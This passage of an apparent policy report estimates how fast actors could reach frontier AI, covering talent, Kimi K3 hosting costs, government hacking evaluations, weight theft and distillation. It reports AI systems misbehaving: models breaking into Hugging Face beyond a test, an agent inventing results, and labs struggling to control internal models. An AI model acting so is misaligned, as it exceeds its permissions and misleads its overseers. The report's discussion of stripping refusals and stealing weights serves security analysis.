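MacKenzie and Spinardi's idea of uninvention therefore applies only weakly to AI. If all large training runs stopped, finished models would keep working without the people who trained them, but the ability to train better ones would fade as staff moved to other jobs and the hardware changed. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Nick Ritchie, 2023) lists the erosion of tacit knowledge, along with changes to materials and institutions, among the things that make disarmament hard to reverse. But most of today's AI experts have decades of work ahead of them, so during a pause of a few years they would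 probably lose practice more than knowledge.

### The people behind DeepSeek

Nobody has published a count of the people who can carry out a frontier training run. The closest substitute is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), which traced the careers of the 223 researchers behind the first five papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The study found that only 24 percent had any ties to the United States, and most of those had spent just one year there.

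Their update for the Hoover Institution, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (June 2026), adds two papers and brings the total to 356 researchers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70 percent ended up in China. Thirty-one researchers appear on all seven papers. The core team was the same size a year earlier, which suggests that DeepSeek has lost few of its central staff.

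China can therefore train frontier researchers without sending them abroad, and refusing them American visas would not remove this part of its latent capability. Foreign experience may still matter for the core researchers, since only ten of the 31 had careers entirely in China, a smaller share than in the whole group.

The 31 researchers are not equivalent to the senior American bomb designers, though the two groups are close in size. Authorship doesn't show who kept the cluster running, and some of the 31 may have contributed to every paper without being hard to replace. Citations are even less informative. The core team's median citation count rose from about 700 to 1,200 in a year, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's own recent papers.

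Outside DeepSeek, the evidence on how concentrated skilled staff are is indirect. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which companies produced 87 and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI released the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. The people with recent practice in building such models therefore work mostly for a few companies, whereas nuclear weapons designers work for governments. A government that wanted to use their skills would have to hire them, or pay or compel their employer.

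### Migration, team moves and travel limits

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. The underlying data measure net flow (arrivals minus departures), so part of the fall may reflect more departures rather than fewer arrivals. The 12-month average for the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, which means the country still gains more people than it loses.

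The flow is also very small compared with the existing workforce. Stanford HAI counts about 220,500 AI authors and inventors in the United States, more than four times as many as in India, which ranks second. This broad group includes specialists in medicine and image processing, and few of its members can have worked on a frontier training run. The data exclude China, so they cannot show whether researchers are leaving the United States for Chinese laboratories.

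Such counts are more useful where the numbers are small. The United Arab Emirates has about 3,100 AI authors and inventors. If its government seized the 5-gigawatt campus planned there, it would probably run short of experienced people before computing power. Many of the 3,100 may also be foreigners who could leave.

National totals don't show the most important moves, in which an experienced group changes employer together. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it became one of the leading developers within a few years. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, including two of its founders. People who move as a group bring all four skills and already know how to work together. A frontier run needs too many specialties for one person to supply, but a single hire may be enough for a simpler technology. Dennis describes how an American physicist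 who wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, brought in one graduate of the laboratory that had invented it.

Chinese officials have begun to treat such people as strategic assets. Citing Bloomberg, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) reports that they undid Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese roots. Since early 2026, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad. In September, Bloomberg's sources said the requirement now also covered the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips. The Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, notes that this is not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether the rule applies to the families of all restricted staff. China already limited travel by nuclear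 scientists, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

A broader regulation took effect on September 15. It lets Chinese officials stop citizens from leaving the country if they break technology export rules and endanger "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). A political scientist in Singapore told AFP, the newspaper's source, that outsiders will learn how widely China applies the rule only from actual cases.

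These limits should help China keep the know-how it has, since a foreign company cannot easily hire a team that needs permission to travel. Over time, though, they could weaken that know-how. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious researchers may now leave early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to restrict. Those who stay will have fewer chances to learn from colleagues abroad.

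### Whether AI models can replace experienced staff

AI developers already use their own models to write code and run experiments, but at experienced laboratories experts still choose the experiments and catch the mistakes. Faster work at these laboratories therefore doesn't prove that the models can replace experts. An analyst assessing a latent actor needs to know how much a strong model would help a team with few or no experts.

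Hacking offers some evidence, since it also depends on scarce, practiced people. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent against about 30 organizations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points. At those rates, the same people could run five to ten times as many operations, minus the time spent checking the agent's work, which was necessary because the agent exaggerated its findings and invented some results. A team in which nobody could do the remaining 10 to 20 percent would have gained much less.

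Finding critical software flaws used to be work for rare specialists, but in 2026 AI laboratories reported that their models had done it. Anthropic announced that a preview of its most advanced model had, on its own, found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had found a previously unknown flaw during a test and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face.

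In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, up from almost none 18 months earlier. The models did much worse at tasks on which they had little training data, such as working out how a finished program functions, and at managing several processes at once. Both weaknesses would matter in a large training run, because tacit knowledge is by definition scarce in written data and a cluster has thousands of processes to manage. A leading developer could reduce the first weakness by training a model on its own internal records, which outsiders don't have.

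Models have improved since then, so it is unwise to rely on these weaknesses. By July, the strongest closed models could finish a 32-step simulated intrusion, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in six or seven of ten attempts. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 finished it in one of ten.

Hacking and model training are different jobs, so this evidence is only suggestive. It supports the view that a team with strong models needs fewer experienced people than it would have two years ago, but not yet that it could do without them. Experienced people are probably hardest to replace when a team has to judge which unpublished method will work at a scale it has never tried.

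If models take over more of the work, access to a model becomes a form of know-how. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy. They contrast it with tacit knowledge, which stays with the people who have it. A skill in a model's weights fits neither definition, because people may be unable to write it down but anyone with the file can copy it.

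An actor's breakout time therefore depends partly on how it gets that help. A team that relies on a hosted American model could lose much of its productivity overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026, and the supplier would have a strong reason to cut it off just as a breakout began. A team using an open-weight model would keep its assistant, though a weaker one. The analyst should ask which model the staff use and whether they would still have it in a crisis.

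### Indicators an analyst can use

No single indicator measures know-how well, but several are available from public sources.

| Indicator | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs completed | The team once had all the necessary skills | Key staff may have left; an adapted copy of another developer's model can look like a full run |
| The same core authors on successive papers | The team has stayed together | Papers may omit the engineers who ran the cluster, and secretive developers publish little |
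| Notable models released | Recent practice | Counts vary with the compiler's choices and ignore how advanced each model is |
| AI researchers in the country | The pool from which an actor could recruit | Few have worked on a frontier run |
| Net migration | Whether the pool is growing | One experienced team can matter more than hundreds of arrivals |
| Travel restrictions | Whom a government considers hard to replace | Reports depend on unnamed sources, and officials may restrict people for other reasons |
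| Access to strong AI models | How much work the staff can hand over | The supplier may withdraw access, and the staff may not know how to check the results |

Counts of notable models call for particular caution. For 2025, Stanford HAI's full chapter lists 50 from the United States and 30 from China, while its web summary of the same chapter lists 59 and 35. Alibaba also released more notable models than Anthropic, although Anthropic's best models were stronger.

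Completed training runs are the best evidence of know-how because they leave outsiders less to guess, which is also why Hymans and Gratias prefer nuclear tests to stocks of material. But a latent actor has not yet completed a frontier run, so the analyst has to judge how well its experience with smaller runs would carry over. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A team whose largest run was that size would need about 800 times as much compute to reach the mid-2026 trend of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. It would have practiced all four skills, but it would encounter many of the faults of a very large cluster for the first time.

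Practice on smaller projects has similar limits. Staff who adapted open-weight models in a European laboratory like the one Ward-Jackson and McBride propose would stay skilled in data preparation and reinforcement learning, but they would learn much less about running 100,000 chips. A European government that wanted the option of training a large model from scratch would therefore also need staff who had done so elsewhere.

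## Assessing released, stolen and imitated models

An actor can skip the training run if somebody else has already done it. It can download a model with public weights, steal one with private weights, or train its own model to imitate one that it can only query. Downloading or stealing gives it a finished model within hours. Imitation takes longer and usually produces a weaker copy.

### What the weights give an actor

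Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, and other companies were running the model the same day. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how a hosting company with no ties to Moonshot got the model running that day from the public download. Willison (2026) found seven companies already offering it through one marketplace, most at Moonshot's own price. The license requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, but a hostile government would probably ignore that requirement.

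The holder can also copy the model without limit and fine-tune it (train it further on new data). The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a closed developer can monitor its users, ban some of them or withdraw the model. These measures don't work on a copy in someone else's data center. Fine-tuning can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

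Further training can add a great deal to a model's capability. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model it announced in October is K3 with far more training after the initial run. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws rose from 33.3 to 81 percent. Someone who had only downloaded K3 would have struggled to do the same, because Moonshot used practice tasks from hundreds of fields, along with software and staff that did not come with the weights.

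Most releases also omit the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open models and found that none came with a full account of its data. Moonshot released a fair amount by comparison. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists a technical report, fast code for parts of the model, and tools for running agents. To build a successor, a team would still need its own data, a large cluster, and people with experience using one.

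But the model can help with that work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* says that late in K3's development, an early version did most of the team's kernel optimization (rewriting the low-level programs that run on the chips).

Stolen model weights and a stolen bomb design have almost opposite strengths and weaknesses. The design explains how to build the weapon, but the thief still has to obtain the fissile material, and the Soviet Union needed four years even with Klaus Fuchs's detailed description. Weights are a finished product, but they don't explain how the model was made. The thief needs chips to run the model, but can rent them by the hour and reuse them. Stolen weights can therefore take an actor past a fixed threshold almost immediately. If the threshold moves, the actor catches up with the frontier as of one date, then falls behind again unless it can improve the model itself.

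### How many chips it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, and 8 bits to a byte, they take up

2.8 × 10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB).

An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so a 1,400 GB copy of the model needs at least 18 H100s (1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5), not counting working memory.

The real file is somewhat larger. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a popular program for running models, confirms that Moonshot released the weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. But this format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of numbers, and some parts of the model use more than 4 bits. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) reports a measured download size of 1,561 GB, which raises the minimum to 20 chips.

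In practice, running K3 took 32 H100s. The software splits every layer of the model into equal shares, and K3's dimensions allow 16 or 32 shares but no number in between. Sixteen H100s can't hold the model, so Hyperstack, a cloud company, used 32. One day after the release, it had the model answering questions eleven minutes after starting the software. The chips cost $64 an hour at Hyperstack's cheapest rate, or about $560,000 for a year.

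Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. vLLM lists a minimum of 16 Nvidia B200s, and the model barely fits on a machine with eight B300s. A user of Moonshot AI's download page reported running it on 16 H200s. The strictest treaty proposal, by Scher and colleagues, would monitor clusters above 16 H100e. Sixteen H200s count as exactly 16 H100e, so they would escape monitoring. So would 32 of the slower H20s, which have enough memory for K3 but count as only about 5 H100e.

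Serving many people takes far more hardware, because every conversation in progress needs working memory and a share of the chips' time. Hyperstack's 32 H100s could handle at most 49 requests at once. The 16 H200s handled 54, but produced only 147 tokens per second in total, or fewer than three per request.

Well-tuned B300s do much better. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) measured 6,083 tokens per second per chip on coding work, with each user receiving 50 per second. The 6,083 includes the tokens that the model reads, and a coding agent reads much more than it writes, so dividing by 50 gives far too many users per chip (122). Each chip could serve about 12 users if we assume that a tenth of the tokens are output, or about one if we assume a hundredth.

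| Chip | Basis | Chips for 1,000 simultaneous requests | Chips for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 49 requests per 32 chips | 672 | 6,560 |
| H200 | 54 slow requests per 16 chips | 304 | 2,976 |
| B300 | One tenth of tokens are output | 88 | 824 |
| B300 | One hundredth of tokens are output | 824 | 8,224 |

The figures in the first two rows come from quick trials in the week of the release, and careful tuning would lower them. Still, a small team of hackers could work with a few dozen chips, while a ministry offering K3 to the public would need hundreds or thousands. Both numbers are far below the 800,000 H100e that a 90-day frontier training run would have needed on the mid-2026 trend.

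### What governments found when they tested Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the most detailed official evaluation of the model, but it covers only hacking. UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published the results on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

They used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, with milestones ranging from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step intrusion into a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

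| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (best earlier open-weight model) | Best closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws used to run the attacker's code | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the intrusion | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Intrusions completed | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 or 7 of 10 |

K3 was therefore the best open-weight model at hacking but well behind the closed ones. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

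The comparison has several limits. The institutes turned off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have had less help from those models than the table suggests. The way Moonshot hosted K3 restricted which tests the institutes could run, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than those for other models. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately built in a route to the target.

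An attacker can also make use of a one-in-ten success rate by trying repeatedly. If attempts are independent, ten of them give a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). Against a real company, though, the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

These results are already out of date. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot published K3's successor in early November. Moonshot says it removed hacking material from the training data so that the open release would not exceed what freely available models could already do. Constantin reports that a version trained with the material solved 90.5 percent of Moonshot's exploit tasks, compared with 81 percent for the released one. The removal doubled the failure rate, but the model kept most of the ability, and someone with suitable data could try to train the rest back in. Moonshot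 puts a rival open model from DeepSeek at 85.7 percent. Moonshot's test differs from ExploitBench, so these scores do not show how K3.1 Pro would have done in the government evaluation.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are about three months behind public closed models in general capability, according to the newest estimate. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight model's score on a broad index and looked up when a public closed model first reached it. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

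| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Dborin (2026), in *Prediction* | June 2026 | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
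| UK AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |

K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The gap has grown by a day every day since, and it will drop again when somebody publishes a better model.

How long open-weight developers take to match a particular closed model matters more to a defender. Raschka's dates imply that Anthropic's Fable 5 set its score around June 9. K3.1 Pro passed that score on November 4, so open-weight developers needed at most 148 days. That is more than twice K3.1 Pro's lag at release, because K3.1 Pro also matched a newer version of Fable.

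Forecasts that the gap will close have not done well. Dborin showed that a trend line based on one popular index put the gap at zero on December 3, 2026, but he doubted this because the average gap over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat. He was right, since Raschka found a three-month gap on that date using a related index. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using the same benchmarks for models from every period, because each benchmark reflects the time when it was designed.

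Open-weight models tend to lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks and nearly seven months earlier on simulated intrusions. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The comparison leaves out closed models released after February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured, and UK AISI does not assume that open-weight developers will repeat them as quickly.

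The cheapest open-weight models partly make up for their lag with low prices. In UK AISI's tests, a full intrusion attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run the weaker V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 attempt.

### Leaks and thefts

The first famous leak of a large language model involved Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. Hobbyists were soon running the smallest version on laptops. The damage was limited because LLaMA was much less capable than the best models of the time, and Meta published its successor openly that July.

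The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 a professional hacker working alone. Level 3 should stop a criminal group or an insider, with about ten people, several months and $1 million. Level 4 should stop a routine operation by a leading intelligence service, with a hundred people, a year and $10 million. Level 5 should stop that service's top-priority operations, with a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND judged that no developer could reach level 5 without years of work and government help.

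Developers have improved their security since then. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than a hundred new security controls, meant mainly to stop groups without a state's resources. One of them limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This works because the files are so large. Hyperstack downloaded K3 in about 32 minutes. At a thousandth of that speed, the download would take about 22 days, which gives the owner time to notice.

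Attackers have also improved, so RAND's levels may now overstate a developer's protection. RAND describes attackers partly by how many skilled people they have, and AI agents can do much of those people's work. If agents multiply a team's output five to ten times, as the 2025 espionage campaign suggests they might, a level 3 group of ten could do the work of 50 to 100 people, close to the staff of a level 4 operation. It would still lack an intelligence service's money, recruited insiders and physical access.

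The confirmed cases since LLaMA have involved people with legitimate access more often than outside hackers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage for taking confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that links them. Those files contained engineering knowledge not found in model weights. An outside hacker got into OpenAI's internal message forum in 2023 but, according to the *New York Times*, did not reach the systems where the company builds its models.

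OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but in that case no person had chosen the target. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who had reduced the models' safeguards and failed to isolate the models properly. Hugging Face stores model files for thousands of developers, and some of those files are private, so someone could use the same skills to try to steal weights.

None of these cases involved a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. That gives outsiders little assurance that no such theft has happened, because an inventory would not reveal a copied file and neither the thief nor an embarrassed developer has much reason to disclose the theft.

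### Stronger models that nobody can download

Stealing a model could give an actor more capability than downloading one, because the best models are not public. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 24, 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the article, many employees doubt that anyone can release the strongest of these models safely, and the companies have struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Raschka says that developers may have reached his scores earlier with private models.

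The best open-weight model is about three months behind the public frontier. Someone who stole the best internal model would therefore be ahead of someone who downloaded the best open one by those three months plus the internal frontier's lead over the public one. Axios does not say how large that lead is, but in the spring of 2026 it was at least about two months for Anthropic, which was already testing Mythos Preview with outsiders in April and offered Fable 5 to the public in June. With the same lead today, a thief would gain about five months, and more if the companies keep their models internal for longer.

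A stolen internal model might also lack the safeguards that developers add before a release. If its own developer has trouble controlling it, a less experienced thief would probably have more trouble. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Withholding a dangerous model keeps it from ordinary criminals, but the model becomes more valuable to steal the longer it is withheld. A developer that stops releasing its best models therefore needs better security than one that releases them promptly.

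An analyst should therefore record the public and internal frontiers separately, and give the internal one as a range.

### Learning from another model's answers

A developer can distill a stronger model without access to its weights, by training its own model (the student) on the answers that the stronger one (the teacher) gives to any customer. These answers are most useful when they include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then learn the steps as well as the result.

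An actor with the weights can distill a model more efficiently than a customer can. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (163,840 tokens for K3). A customer usually sees only the token the model picked. Someone who runs the model can see all the probabilities and train the student model to match them, so the student learns more from each token.

Researchers disagree about how much capability a model gains through distillation. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but more careful tests showed that the models mostly copied ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks their training examples did not cover. The researchers concluded that a better base model would help more than imitation.

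DeepSeek's results two years later were much stronger. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by its R1 model. On a hard mathematics competition, R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters (about a twentieth of R1's size), solved 72.6 percent. The same base model reached only 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples.

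The two findings are compatible. Distillation works well for a skill when the examples cover it thoroughly and the student model already has a good base, but much less well as a substitute for broad knowledge. The student also rarely surpasses its teacher, so distillation helps an actor catch up more than it helps the actor take the lead.

This may be one reason K3 scores near the frontier on general tests but poorly on exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation. A student model can learn only from the outputs its teacher model produces, and American developers block much of the work on exploits. But K3.1 Pro improved greatly three months later, which suggests that Moonshot could build the skill with its own training, whatever K3 had learned from other models.

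Chinese developers have used the method on a large scale, according to American companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each produced 2,000 tokens, which is assumed here, the total was

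16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens.

The exchanges' 32 billion tokens are about a thousandth of the tens of trillions in a large model's initial training, so they could not have replaced that stage. They could have been very useful in the later stage, where DeepSeek got its results from 800,000 examples. At $15 per million tokens, the price Willison gives for K3's output, they would have cost only $480,000.

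The American companies have responded by looking for groups of accounts that ask similar questions in unusual volumes, checking customers' identities more carefully, and sharing information about suspects with each other and with cloud companies. Some show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. Anthropic has also worked on making its models' answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. These measures seem to have had some effect, since a source quoted by Reuters partly blamed them for the delay to Z.AI's next model.

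These defenses can inconvenience honest customers, who may want to see the full reasoning or may look suspicious because they send a lot of questions. They also cannot protect a model whose weights are public. A developer that loses all access to Claude can still run K3.1 Pro on its own chips and use it as a teacher, with every probability visible. K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind the public frontier.

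## Estimating how long the step to the frontier would take

To estimate breakout time, an analyst lists what the actor still lacks and works out how long each missing item would take to get. The actor can work on some items at once, so only the slowest of these counts. Other steps have to follow one another, so their times add up. For a new model, this gives

breakout time = slowest preparation + trial runs + final training run + finishing work.

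Preparation means hiring a team, collecting data and getting the chips to work together. Finishing work means the reinforcement learning and testing after the initial training.

Building a data center can take much longer than putting chips into service in a finished one. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the construction time of a gigawatt data center at 2.1 years. The cloud company CoreWeave used to need about three months to install chips after they arrived and had cut this to weeks by late 2025, according to Epoch AI. A final training run should rarely last more than nine months, since a rival that starts later with better chips and methods could finish first.

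| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hire a team that has trained large models | 3–12 months | Assumption |
| Install chips after delivery | 1–3 months | CoreWeave |
| Build a gigawatt data center | About 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Trial runs | 3–6 months | Assumption |
| Final training run | 3–9 months | Epoch AI for the upper end |
| Finishing work | 1–3 months | Assumption |

### Three hypothetical actors

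The examples below use a fixed threshold and a moving one. Both start at the level of the best public models in early December 2026. Unreleased models don't count for either. The calculations assume that training a model to the December level from scratch takes 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the size of a frontier training run on the mid-2026 trend.

| Hypothetical actor | Fixed threshold | Moving threshold |
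|---|---|---|
| Middle power with 50,000 H100e and open weights | 3–10 months by downloading a model, 19–30 months by training one | Stays 3–10 months behind if others keep publishing, otherwise falls further behind |
| Skilled laboratory with 50,000 H100e that has lost 100,000 more | 4–15 months | Out of reach without new chips; 8–11 months behind after a year |
| Holder of stolen frontier weights with 500 H100e | Days to 2 months | Reached at the same time, then lost within months |

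The middle power has a working data center but nobody who has trained a large model. Its quickest route to the frontier is to wait for someone else to publish a good enough model. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about three months on a general index, and they took at most 148 days to match Fable 5. The wait could be longer for some abilities. *How far behind are open models* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot prepare for. The middle power's chips hardly affect this wait, but they determine how many copies of the model it can run afterwards.

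If developers stopped publishing weights, the middle power would have to train its own model. In nine months, at 40 percent utilization, its chips could complete

50,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 2.33 × 10^7 ≈ 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

This is less than a fifth of what it needs, so training methods would have to become 5.3 times as efficient before it could start the final run. That takes about 9 months if the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, and 18 months if it falls threefold. Hiring and trial runs, which take 6–18 months, can go on during the wait. Adding the final run and the finishing work gives

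fast case: 9 + 9 + 1 = 19 months
slow case: 18 + 9 + 3 = 30 months.

The fast case is probably too optimistic, because it leaves so little computing power for experiments. The middle power's final run would occupy all its chips for 9 of the 19 months, or 47 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent in the slow case. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute, 12 percent of Z.ai's, and 23 percent even at MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of large-scale distillation. The middle power might save some time by continuing to train Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of starting from scratch.

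An actor would struggle to reach the frontier by buying chips, because the frontier keeps moving. A gigawatt data center started today would be ready in about two years and could then match a frontier training run of 2026. If the current trend continues, frontier runs would be 25 times larger by then.

The skilled laboratory is the developer from the earlier cutoff example, which owned 50,000 H100e and rented another 100,000. It still has its staff, data and latest model. Suppose it was three to five months of work away from the December level, like the leading open-weight developers. With a third of its former computing power, it would need 9–15 months if progress is proportional to compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that progress is proportional to the square root of compute, because additional chips bring diminishing returns. The laboratory would then keep 58 percent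 of its speed and need 5–9 months. If it could rent replacement chips within one to three months, it would need about 4–8 months.

The laboratory has no more chips than the middle power, but it is roughly a year closer to the fixed threshold because it has experienced people and a nearly finished model. It would gradually lose this advantage against the moving threshold, because on its own chips it would make only four to seven months of progress a year. A three-month lag would therefore grow to 8–11 months after a year. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) similarly warns that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, although that figure also reflects American defenses against distillation.

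An actor that has stolen a model's weights needs only chips and software to run it. It could start within days if it also stole the software that runs the model, but its engineers might need two months if they had to write that software themselves. An actor that has not yet stolen the weights would also need time for the theft, which RAND estimates at a year for a routine effort by a leading intelligence service. If the model is about the size of Kimi K3, 500 H100s could run 15 copies and handle about 735 requests at once, at the untuned rate that Hyperstack measured.

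The holder reaches the moving threshold at the same moment but then falls behind as the threshold rises, because its 500 H100e could complete only 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, about 1/1,600 of a frontier run. The stolen model also won't get much cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, but much of that saving comes from switching to newer models, so the holder would miss it by keeping the stolen one.

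### Checking the method against real cases

Three developers have recently come close to the frontier from different starting points.

| Developer | Start | Near-frontier model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Founding, March 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 months |
| DeepSeek | Founding, July 2023 | R1, January 2025 | 18 months |
| Meta | New laboratory announced, June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 10 months |

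xAI began with money and experienced researchers but no chips. It rented 20,000 H100s from Oracle to train Grok 2 while it built its own data center, Colossus, so its staff could practice during construction. By Epoch AI's account, the first 100,000 chips at Colossus were running by September 2024 and another 100,000 by February 2025. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimate that the hardware cost $7 billion. xAI's 23 months fall within the range for the middle power, but the comparison flatters the middle power, which has a quarter as many chips. xAI caught up with a moving threshold because it went from 20,000 chips to 200,000 in well under a year.

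DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of the compute used in the Grok 4 run. DeepSeek had been founded only 18 months before R1's release, but the preparation began earlier, because the company grew out of a hedge fund that already had thousands of Nvidia chips and the engineers to run them. OpenAI had also made it easier to build a reasoning model by showing that the approach worked.

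Meta is the clearest test of how long it takes to get people and methods in place, because it already had the chips. Its new laboratory had about a million H100e at the end of 2025. The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026) reports that Meta spent $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI and put its chief, Alexandr Wang, in charge. Meta then rebuilt its model from scratch over nine months. Adding up the shortest times for hiring, trial runs, a final run and finishing work gives 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 10 months, the same time Meta took. The new model, Muse Spark, was only partly at the frontier. According to *Life After Llama*, it led on some health and multimodal benchmarks but fell short in coding and agentic work.

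The method therefore gives reasonable answers for developers with a great deal of money, unrestricted access to chips and the ability to hire almost anyone. All three cases are also successes, so they may understate the difficulty. Most of the countries that showed interest in centrifuge enrichment had produced no material, and leaving them out would make enrichment look much easier than it is. The 10–23 month range is best read as what a strong entrant can achieve, and a sanctioned or inexperienced one is likely to take longer or fail.

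### What happens to a frozen stock of chips

An actor that stops acquiring chips moves closer to a fixed threshold every year and further from a moving one. Suppose a fixed capability needs 30 times as much training compute as the actor's chips can supply, and the requirement falls threefold a year. The chips become sufficient after

ln 30 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 3.1 years.

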